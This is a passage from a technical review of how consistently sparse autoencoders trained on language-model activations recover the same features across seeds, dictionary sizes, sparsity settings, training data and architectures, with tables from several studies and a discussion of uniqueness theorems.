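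Other results fit this reading. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Lim and colleagues tested how well frequency alone could separate stable features from those with no match in either other run. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia 70M and 0.49 on GPT-2. However, they left out latents that fired fewer than about 76 times per million tokens, including the rarest ones, for which Song and colleagues found the lowest similarity.

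Crowding around a latent was a better predictor. Lim and colleagues measured it as the latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone scored 0.82 on Pythia 70M, and a combination of six statistics from a single run scored 0.87. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be the reliable ones. Because a latent in a crowded region could match a neighbouring direction by accident, they also compared when the latents fire. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

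Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship with frequency. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other dictionaries, and those that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, the trend partly reversed. Many latents without a counterpart fired more often than latents with eight, and frequency tended to fall as similarity rose. One conjecture, from the EleutherAI post, is that more specific latents may replace a latent for a general concept in some cases, and that which cases may depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose later found no evidence of such replacement in their MLP dictionaries, though the available test was not designed for MLPs.

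Part of the difference may come from how each team assigned frequencies. Paulo and Belrose used a latent's frequency in one chosen dictionary, while Song and colleagues assigned each matched pair the lower of its two frequencies. A badly matched pair often contains two unrelated latents, so using the lower frequency moves some bad matches into the rarer groups. This would strengthen the trend in the table even if frequency had no effect. Neither team tested how much this choice matters.

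### Training length

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when features have become consistent across seeds. In Liu's arithmetic model, agreement between seeds kept rising long after the error had levelled off. Stopping training at that point could therefore produce a dictionary that reconstructs well but would contain quite different features with another seed.

Agreement also rises with training in ordinary language models. Lim and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia 70M after 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They excluded latents that rarely fired and those that matched in only one of the other two runs. Of the latents left, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. Song and colleagues saw PW-MCC rise during training for all seven designs they tested on Pythia 160M, and BatchTopK's score was still rising when they stopped at 500 million tokens.

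More training has diminishing returns, however. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell quickly at first and then levelled off, dropping only from about 10% at 1 billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but ever more slowly. As a group, the remaining unstable latents span much the same directions in every run, so they are not random.

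Training length also cannot explain most of the differences between studies. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, far more than the other groups used for their main results, and still found the lowest agreement in the first table. Whether the extra tokens are new text or repeats may also matter.

### Whether ReLU or TopK dictionaries agree more

In early studies, the features of ReLU SAEs seemed to vary little between seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which two runs shared more than 90% of their latents. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), one of the studies they cite, found that standard ReLU SAEs learned similar features from different seeds. It also found that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output, and not to reconstruct any activations, learned quite different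 features in each run.

Paulo and Belrose suggest that the earlier dictionaries agreed so well because they were smaller and used ReLU. Size is a doubtful explanation for the results of Braun and colleagues, whose dictionaries started with 46,080 latents, although only about 26,000 of them remained active in the SAE they examined most closely. That leaves the design itself, and later studies disagree about which design is more consistent:

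| Study | Model | Score | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | GPT-2 | Fraction of shared features | Higher | Lower |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Stable features | 81% | 52% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | PW-MCC | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | PW-MCC | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The results for TopK are fairly consistent across studies. Lim and colleagues found an average best-match similarity of 0.80 on Pythia 160M and 0.76 on GPT-2, close to the PW-MCC scores that Song and colleagues report. The results conflict for ReLU, where agreement between seeds looks excellent in one set of experiments and poor in the other.

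Song and colleagues average similarities, while the other two groups count matches, but this difference cannot explain the whole conflict between their results. In the ReLU dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, 81% of features had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. The average similarity must therefore have been at least 0.54 (0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7), even if every other similarity were zero, and it was probably much higher. Song and colleagues' score for Pythia is only 0.47. One-to-one matching could bring the two figures closer if ReLU dictionaries contained many duplicates, but there is no sign of this.

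**Sparsity.** Researchers have tested this explanation, at least on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues compared a ReLU SAE that averaged 62 active latents per token with a TopK SAE that had 64, and ReLU was still far more stable. Its reconstructions were worse, capturing 83% of the variance in the activations against 89% for TopK. But ReLU was also more stable when the reconstructions were about equally good. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 both captured 86% of the variance, and 76% of the ReLU features were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK features. Paulo and Belrose also report that TopK depended more on the seed than ReLU did after they controlled for sparsity.

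Song and colleagues did not match the sparsity of the ReLU and TopK designs. On Pythia, the best ReLU score came from the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have scored higher. The best TopK score also came from the sparsest setting they tried, with 20 active latents. But on Gemma, the best setting for each design was not at the edge of the range they tested, and TopK still scored clearly higher.

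**Dead latents** are the most plausible explanation for the low ReLU scores, but nobody has tested this directly. A dead latent stays close to its random initialization, so it is unlikely to match well with any latent in another run. Song and colleagues found many more dead latents in their ReLU dictionaries than in their TopK ones, and they say that these lowered the ReLU score, but they do not report a score without them. If working latents had an average similarity of 0.8 and dead ones 0.1, about 47% of the dictionary would have to be dead to give a PW-MCC of 0.47. That share is high, but about 44% of the latents were dead in the ReLU SAE that Braun and colleagues examined.

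Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an extra loss term that trains dead latents. Song and colleagues say they left such a term out of their TopK SAEs, and they describe none for their ReLU SAEs. This could explain why the ReLU results differ so much between the two studies. But dead latents do not always explain low agreement. When Lim and colleagues raised the number of active latents in a TopK SAE to 256, 69% of the dictionary died and only 3.4% of latents were stable. Among working latents, about 16% were stable, still far below the 64% they found with 64 active latents.

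**Model and layer.** Both comparisons that favour ReLU used GPT-2, as did the early reports of high agreement, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. The choice of model could therefore explain the conflicting results. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of designs changed between the two models. JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own firing threshold, rose from second-last on Pythia, with a score of 0.49, to second on Gemma, with 0.74. The two experiments also differed in layer and dictionary size, so even this change may not be due to the model. Choi and colleagues' results for the image model CLIP fall between the conflicting findings, with TopK only slightly ahead of ReLU on decoder similarity.

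ReLU SAEs can be trained in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues kept every decoder direction at length 1, as in the older recipe, while Song and colleagues let the lengths vary and included them in the sparsity penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained for twice as many tokens. Any of these choices could affect agreement between seeds, but neither group isolated their effects.

Theory does not settle the question either. Song and colleagues show that TopK SAEs trained on the same data must learn the same dictionary under ideal conditions, including perfect reconstruction and very varied data. Real SAEs do not meet these conditions. In a small synthetic test, their TopK SAEs recovered the true features much better than ReLU SAEs did (0.97 against 0.63), but the researchers had set k to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. Paulo and Belrose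 suggest instead that TopK training is more likely to reach different solutions, because a small change in the scores can abruptly switch a latent on or off, but they did not test this.

The missing experiment is to train both designs on GPT-2 and Pythia with the same data, dictionary size and sparsity, and report both PW-MCC and agreement rates with and without dead latents. If ReLU matched TopK on Pythia once dead latents were excluded, differences in how many latents survive training would explain most of the conflict. If TopK still had higher agreement across seeds on Pythia and ReLU still had higher agreement on GPT-2, the more reproducible design would depend on the model.

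## Agreement when dictionary size, sparsity or data changes

Two groups that study the same layer will rarely choose the same dictionary size, sparsity and training text. These choices affect how well two seeds agree and which features an SAE learns. The training text seems to change the learned features most, though the evidence is limited. Moderate changes in sparsity seem to change them about as much as a new seed does. A larger dictionary tends to contain most of a smaller one's features, but it also contains many that the smaller one lacks.

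### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from earlier work in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three, one that fired on letters, one on digits and one on passages that encode ordinary text. Both dictionaries cover base64, but one-to-one matching can pair the broad latent with only one of the narrow ones, so at least two of the three would probably count as missing.

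In feature absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Because "lion" always starts with L, the "lion" latent can encode both pieces of information, and the general latent doesn't need to fire. This reduces the number of active latents by one, but it gives the general latent an exception that isn't apparent from its description. An SAE of a different size may have no "lion" latent, in which case its general latent would fire on "lion". The two SAEs' general latents could then have similar decoder directions but fire on different inputs.

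### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and used a method they call stitching to compare them.

Stitching inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checks the reconstruction error. The error falls if the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rises if the smaller SAE already had this information and now adds it twice. Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the researchers used decoder similarity as a shortcut. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to lower the error, and the researchers called these novel latents. Latents above the cut-off tended to raise it. They called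 these reconstruction latents and inserted them only after removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with an SAE of 768 latents. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the closest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. Both SAEs reconstructed text worse where this latent fired, but the smaller SAE's error rose twice as much. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some features altogether, not just representing the same features more coarsely.

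The other 879 latents each resembled at least one latent in the smaller dictionary. Since the smaller dictionary has only 768 latents, some of those must have resembled more than one latent in the larger dictionary, as feature splitting predicts. Leask and colleagues also found latents in the larger dictionary that each resembled several in the smaller one.

Changing the seed explains little of the mismatch between SAEs of different sizes. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, but only 57% of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had one in the SAE half its size.

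The right cut-off also depends on the language model. Leask and colleagues repeated the test on two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and found that latents with a similarity above about 0.4 tended to be redundant. The usual cut-off of 0.7 would therefore count some latents as missing from the smaller dictionary even though it contains most of their information.

### Latents that break into parts

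Latents in a large dictionary can also be combinations of simpler features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the nine-latent solution because it is sparser, even though it adds no information.

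Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Some results were less tidy, such as a latent for the Android operating system, which it broke into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

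The researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. This is fairly good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations of features from smaller ones. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts it found usually don't fully account for a latent.

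Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose one to suit their task. If so, SAEs with different dictionary sizes may disagree because they describe the same activations at different levels of detail, and not only because of measurement error.

### Which dictionary is the base

The agreement rate between dictionaries of unequal size depends on which dictionary's size is the denominator. Suppose one dictionary has 1,000 latents, another has 4,000, and one-to-one matching finds 800 pairs. The agreement rate is 80% if we divide by the size of the smaller dictionary and 20% if we divide by the size of the larger one. Even if every latent in the smaller dictionary had a match, the second rate would be only 25%.

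In an independent researcher's informal forum study of GPT-2, about 89% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a match in a dictionary of 12,288, but only 26% of the larger dictionary's latents had a match in the smaller one. The second figure is slightly above the 25% ceiling for one-to-one matching because the study used nearest-neighbour matching, which allows several latents to share a match. About 3,140 latents in the larger dictionary matched about 2,740 in the smaller one.

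Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, used the smaller dictionary as the base. They studied a small transformer that generates molecules written as strings of text, and trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 16 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. The table gives the share of the smaller dictionary's latents that had a match in the larger one, with a strict cut-off of 0.9:

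| Layer | 4x in 8x | 8x in 16x | 4x in 16x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 23% | 47% |
| 1 | 79% | 82% | 72% |
| 2 | 68% | 74% | 49% |
| 3 | 58% | 65% | 38% |
| 4 | 45% | 61% | 27% |
| 5 | 35% | 53% | 27% |

Recovery falls with depth from layer 1 onwards, and is lower when the sizes differ by a factor of four than by a factor of two. Many of the failures in deeper layers only narrowly miss the cut-off. In layers 3 to 5, the average best similarity between the 8x and 16x dictionaries was still 0.86 to 0.91, so a cut-off of 0.7 would probably give much higher recovery rates. Varadi and colleagues suggest that feature splitting could explain the pattern, but did not test this. They also describe the early layers as stable, which is true of layer 1 but not of layer 0, where the 8x and 16x dictionaries agreed worst of all. Every comparison in the table changes the size and retrains the SAE, so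 the table cannot separate the effect of size from that of the seed.

### Seed agreement in larger dictionaries

Two large dictionaries of the same size seem to agree with each other less than two small ones do. Paulo and Belrose found this pattern in their January 2025 preprint and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale. In the forum study, agreement between two seeds on one dataset also fell, from 83% with 3,072 latents to 55% with 12,288.

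Gerasimov and colleagues found a less regular pattern. The table adds two larger sizes to the stable shares given earlier for 16,384 latents:

| Model | Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia 160M | 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia 160M | 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
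| Pythia 160M | 10 | 46% | 53% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 56% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

Between the smallest and largest sizes, the stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, though by less than two percentage points in two of them. It rose sharply in layer 4 of Pythia. In layer 7 of the same model, it fell sharply at the largest size, where the share of unstable features rose from 10% to 47%. Such a sudden change suggests a training problem at that size more than a gradual effect of scale, but the paper does not explain it.

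A larger dictionary can have more reproducible features even when a smaller share of its features is reproducible. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the stable share fell from 45% to 43%, but the number of stable features rose from about 7,300 to 28,300. Even in layer 7 of Pythia, the number more than doubled. A researcher who wants as many reproducible features as possible might therefore prefer the larger dictionary, as long as they can tell which features are stable.

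### Sparsity

For TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents lowers agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia 160M, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. The latter also tested JumpReLU, which was much less sensitive:

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance captured | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 48 | 88% | 56% | 8% |
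| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84% | 62% | 5% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

With TopK, the dictionary became less stable as reconstruction improved. With JumpReLU, tripling the number of active latents lowered the stable share of the dictionary by only about two percentage points. When both designs captured 90% of the variance, JumpReLU's dictionary was more stable. The effect of sparsity therefore depends on how the SAE enforces it, so a result for TopK may not apply to other designs.

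Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a stricter limit on active latents leaves the SAE less freedom to reach different solutions. Absorption is a less likely explanation. Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption gets worse with fewer active latents and longer training, whereas agreement between seeds improves in both cases. But absorption also gets worse as dictionaries grow, so it could still contribute to the effect of dictionary size on agreement.

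Choosing the smallest k because of these results would worsen reconstruction, and a badly chosen k can produce features that are consistent but wrong.

Changing k also changes which features appear. In the forum study, TopK dictionaries with k = 16 and k = 32 shared 55% of their features on one dataset, about the same as the overlap between two seeds at k = 16. Between k = 16 and k = 64, agreement fell to 43%. On a second dataset, the same comparisons gave 50% and 33%, compared with 56% for two seeds.

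### The amount of training data

An SAE can reconstruct activations well with far less data than it needs to settle on a reproducible set of features. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule:

| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
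|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Reconstruction converged much sooner. The researchers replaced the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of its ability to predict text the model kept. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the 5-million-token SAEs were on average 0.7 percentage points behind the reference, and the 50-million-token SAEs 0.2 points. An SAE could therefore pass the usual quality check while sharing only 2% of its features with the reference.

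The small dictionaries were still related to the reference. For BatchTopK on Gemma with 5 million tokens, encoder and decoder matching already gave the same partner for 67% of latents, although the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. The results also depend heavily on the cut-off. For BatchTopK on Qwen with 50 million tokens, 18% of features passed at 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. Loose matches can still be misleading. In one weakly matched pair, the 5-million-token latent fired on the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner fired on mathematical formatting and code.

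The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compare probably shared a seed, which makes the figures harder to interpret. In two of the three example pairs they list, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, such as latent 2782 in each. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If they did share a seed, the table shows only the effect of changing the data, and agreement with a differently seeded reference could be even lower.

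The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed, but it also says that the SAE used each selected activation only once. At the stated batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations would last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. Unless the runs with less data reused activations or had smaller batches, they had far fewer updates. Some of the effect could therefore come from shorter training, which lowers agreement even when the data stay the same.

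The agreement between two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds would be a useful baseline. If they shared only 35% of their features, the 29% for BatchTopK on Gemma would be close to the limit set by seed differences, but if they shared 80%, most of the effect of data would come after the first 50 million tokens.

### The source of the training data

The forum study suggests that changing the dataset changes the feature list more than changing the seed does. It used layer 8 of GPT-2 and dictionaries of 12,288 latents. SAEs trained on the same dataset with different seeds shared about 55% of their features, while SAEs trained on different datasets shared 6% to 29%. The lowest overlap was between TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and RedPajama, a broad collection dominated by web text. This is unsurprising, since children's stories contain few legal citations or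 lines of code. But even the highest overlap, between the broad collections RedPajama and the Pile, was only about half the overlap between seeds.

The SAEs in the dataset comparisons appear to have shared a seed, which, if anything, should have made them agree more. Although their features differed, SAEs trained on one dataset reconstructed activations from the other datasets reasonably well.

This ranking is useful because it compares several factors in one study, but it is still weak evidence. The study covers one layer of one small model, with only one pair of seeds for each setting. Training may also have been too short, since only about 70% of features in one run matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens. An SAE that is still changing this quickly could exaggerate the effect of the dataset.

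Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling of activations from one dataset with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. The second method favours unusually large activations, and it gave worse reconstructions but usually produced latents that a language model could describe more accurately. These are differences in quality rather than feature agreement, but they make it likely that the sampling method also affects which features the autoencoder learns.

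### Retraining the language model

Some studies retrain the language model itself from a new seed and then compare SAEs across the resulting models. Two language models with the same design and training text can represent information differently, so disagreement between their SAEs is only weak evidence that SAE training itself is hard to reproduce.

*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026) compares nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one copy usually reconstructed another copy's internal activations worse than predicting their average would. After McCann rotated the second copy's activations to line up with the first's, the same SAE captured 85% to 99% of their variance. McCann concludes that the models represent similar information in coordinate systems that differ by a random rotation. However, the post also reports an average best match of more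 than 0.9 between decoder directions from different copies, which is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, so this explanation needs independent confirmation. The result concerns differences between language models and should not be used to estimate an SAE's repeatability.

### Dictionaries from different groups

Each study above compares SAEs from a single group, either the researchers' own or those in one public collection such as Gemma Scope. None measures reproducibility in the strict sense, which would require comparing dictionaries from different groups.

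Most of the dictionaries needed for such a comparison already exist. Google DeepMind, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues have all trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Anyone with access to the weights could match these dictionaries after checking that all four groups number layers the same way and adjusting for any differences in how they scaled activations.

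Sparse autoencoders from different groups would probably agree less than two seeds from one group, because the training text, design, sparsity and often the dictionary size would all change together. Results from changing one factor at a time cannot be used to predict how much less, since the effects may overlap. For example, a feature that disappears when the dataset changes might also have disappeared with a new seed.

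## Why training runs settle on different features

Under certain ideal conditions, two SAEs must learn the same dictionary. Real training violates some of these conditions, and nobody can check whether it meets the rest. The main suspected causes of disagreement are dictionaries of the wrong size, features that share a small subspace, concepts with no natural set of directions, and encoders that assign the wrong activations. More training could reduce some of this disagreement but not all of it.

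### When two runs should agree

An SAE with a sparsity limit of k rebuilds each activation vector from at most k directions. If two different codes could produce the same vector, the data could not show which code was right. The spark condition rules this out. For a dictionary D and any two codes f and f′ with at most k nonzero entries each, it requires that

Df = Df′ implies f = f′

Equivalently, any 2k directions in the dictionary must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

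Song and colleagues base their case for TopK SAEs on a uniqueness theorem that Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved for sparse codes in general. Suppose that every data vector is an exact sum of at most k directions from D, that D meets the spark condition, and that the data contain enough different combinations. If another dictionary D′ of the same size also rebuilds every vector exactly from at most k directions, then

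D′ = DPS

where P changes the order of the directions and S changes their lengths or flips them. The two dictionaries are then the same for practical purposes. In the original theorem, only the dictionary that generated the data has to meet the spark condition, while Song and colleagues require it of both.

The proof is short when k = 1. Each data vector is a multiple of one direction in D, and D′ must rebuild it as a multiple of one of its own directions. Two directions in D can't match the same direction in D′, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. The directions therefore pair off one to one. For larger k, a similar argument applies to the subspaces spanned by groups of k directions, but getting from these subspaces back to single directions takes much more work. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a related result for SAEs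 themselves, assuming that features are extremely sparse.

The theorem needs a lot of data. With randomly drawn vectors, k + 1 examples of every possible combination of k features are enough. Song and colleagues' small synthetic test had 16 features with three active at a time, which gives 560 combinations, and its 50,000 data points covered each one about 90 times. A dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active has more than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, so a billion training tokens can cover almost none of them. This much data may not be necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) showed in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that far fewer combinations can be enough, but their proof still requires an impossible number of examples.

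Song and colleagues say the theorem applies to a TopK SAE only if the SAE reconstructs the data almost perfectly and its encoder passes a round-trip test, in which decoding any sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code. Passing this test guarantees the spark condition. An encoder returns only one code for each vector, so it would fail the test if two different sparse codes decoded to the same vector.

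Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly. Researchers can estimate the round-trip error on a sample of codes, but they can't verify that the data contain enough combinations, because this depends on the unknown true features. Checking the spark condition directly is NP-hard, so no known method is practical for a large dictionary. A dictionary of randomly drawn directions almost always meets the condition if the activation vector has at least 2k entries, but a language model's features may be arranged quite differently.

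A dictionary can be nearly unique even when reconstruction has a small error. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the difference between two dictionaries is at most proportional to the error if the error is below a certain limit. Above the limit, a dictionary could, for instance, replace two features with their average and leave a latent unused.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves a similar result for both dictionaries and codes. Its main condition is roughly that the latents used for the same input, or for any two inputs, point in nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers can estimate this condition from a trained SAE. On Pythia 160M, a penalty that brought SAEs closer to meeting it lowered the average similarity between runs from 0.87 to 0.86. Failure to meet the condition was therefore probably not the main obstacle to agreement between dictionaries.

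### Too many or too few latents

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are true features. Garfinkle and Hillar extend it to larger dictionaries, but their guarantee covers fewer features with each extra latent. If more than one feature can be active at a time, it covers none by the time the dictionary has twice as many latents as there are true features.

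Song and colleagues tested both kinds of mismatch on synthetic data with eight active features per example:

| True features | Latents | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many latents, each run recovered the true features well but learned several near-copies of many of them. Suppose an autoencoder has four latents for two perpendicular features, A and B. One run learns three copies of A and one of B, and another learns one copy of A and three of B. Both runs have learned both features, but one-to-one matching gives only two good pairs. The two spare copies of A have to be matched with the two spare copies of B, which brings the average similarity down to 0.5.

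The scores in the top row also cover different sets of latents. The comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while the comparison between runs uses all 160, including the spares.

Exact duplicate features probably cause little of the disagreement between real TopK dictionaries. Nearest-neighbour matching does not count duplicates as disagreement, yet it gives almost the same results as one-to-one matching.

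With too few latents, each run must omit or blend most of the features, and different runs omit and blend different ones. The figures in the bottom row probably overstate how much the runs had in common. A nearly identical test, with scores of 0.74 and 0.62, used activations with only 20 dimensions. In such a small space, the best match among 800 random directions has an absolute cosine of roughly 0.67, and one-to-one matches between two sets of 80 random directions average roughly 0.5. Much of each score could therefore be due to chance.

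An SAE can also run short of latents because most SAEs allow only positive activations, so they need two latents for a feature that can point either way. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on synthetic data with 4,096 such features and 4,096 latents. The average similarity between TopK runs rose from 0.61 to 0.94 when the SAE could use negative activations. The same change on Pythia 160M raised the score only from 0.81 to 0.87, so two-way features are probably a minor cause of disagreement between runs on that model.

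### Uneven concept frequencies

A single dictionary can have too many latents for some concepts and too few for others, because some concepts are much more common. Song and colleagues divided 800 synthetic features into ten groups of 80 and made the second group half as common as the first, the third group a third as common, and so on. They then trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents for each group was roughly proportional to

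p^1.34

where p is the group's share of the data. Because the exponent is above 1, common groups got more than their share. The first group was ten times as common as the last but got about 22 times as many latents by this formula, or 36 compared with fewer than two.

Even the first group had fewer latents than features in that test. A larger test had 50,000 groups of eight features and an SAE with 1,000 latents. If the same exponent applied there, the most common group would get about 67 latents for its eight features, while groups ranked below about 22nd would have fewer latents than features. Runs could then disagree about common features because each run could learn different valid copies of them, and about rare features because each run learned only some of them. In the larger test, latents that fired more often had closer matches in other runs, which suggests that a shortage of latents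 reduces agreement between runs more than a surplus does.

Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so we can't tell which of its concepts have too few latents. Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contain features missing from smaller ones, which suggests that such shortages are common. But firing frequency explained only a small part of the variation in similarity between real SAEs, so uneven frequencies are unlikely to be the main cause of disagreement, except perhaps for the rarest features.

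### Features that share a small subspace

Suppose three features of equal length lie in the same plane and point east, north and north-east. The east and north features add up to about 1.41 times the north-east feature, so two different sparse codes produce the same vector and the spark condition fails. An SAE could also reconstruct every point in the plane from other sets of axes, so different seeds could lead to different axes even if every run found the same plane.

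Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrestricted random directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. They made each data point by adding eight of the 100 features at equal strength, so each point contained 1.6 features from the plane on average. They then trained TopK SAEs with different seeds. The 80 unrestricted features reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs did find the region, since the subspaces that different runs learned for these 20 features overlapped clearly more than expected by chance.

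The figure of 0.25 is about what random directions in a plane would give if each latent were compared with only one latent from another run. Two such directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 when they are within about 46 degrees of each other, which happens 25% of the time. But if each run had placed 20 latents around the same plane, almost every latent would have had a close neighbour in the other runs. So either the comparison was one to one or many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane.

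Better methods might still recover the features in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contribution of the other latents, and clustered the remainder. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the original latents were, so the data contained information about the individual features that SAE training had not used. This check required knowing how many features were in the plane, so it would be hard to apply to a real model.

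For GPT-2, the researchers measured the effective rank of the stable and unstable latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions fills evenly. The unstable latents had an effective rank of 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, while the stable ones filled about 80%. The unstable latents of one run also spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another, but two subspaces that large would overlap a great deal by chance.

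Gerasimov and colleagues found stronger evidence with a simple classifier, which they trained to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. It worked almost as well on other runs, with an F1 score of about 0.7. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the unstable latents and wrongly flags few others. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2, since about a tenth of them are. Unstable latents therefore come from similar parts of the space in every run, even though their individual directions differ. The researchers say this supports their explanation but doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

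### Concepts with no natural set of directions

The 20 features in the plane were real directions that the SAEs failed to find, but some concepts may have no correct directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously or form a cycle, such as temperatures, colours, years and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such concepts lie along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. When the researchers moved an activation from one day's average position towards the next day's, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the model seems to use this structure.

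Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of latents spans the whole shape, and their activations give the position along it, as coordinates do.
- **Shattering.** Each latent covers its own section of the shape, with little overlap.
- **Dilution.** Many latents cover overlapping sections, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

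When a model represents the days of the week as a loop in a plane, training runs can learn different latents for it. If the latents act as coordinates on the plane, a rotated set of coordinates works equally well. If they cover sections of the loop, one run might give each day its own latent while another has one latent for the weekend and several for the working week. The two runs' dictionaries could reconstruct the activations equally well but have few matching directions.

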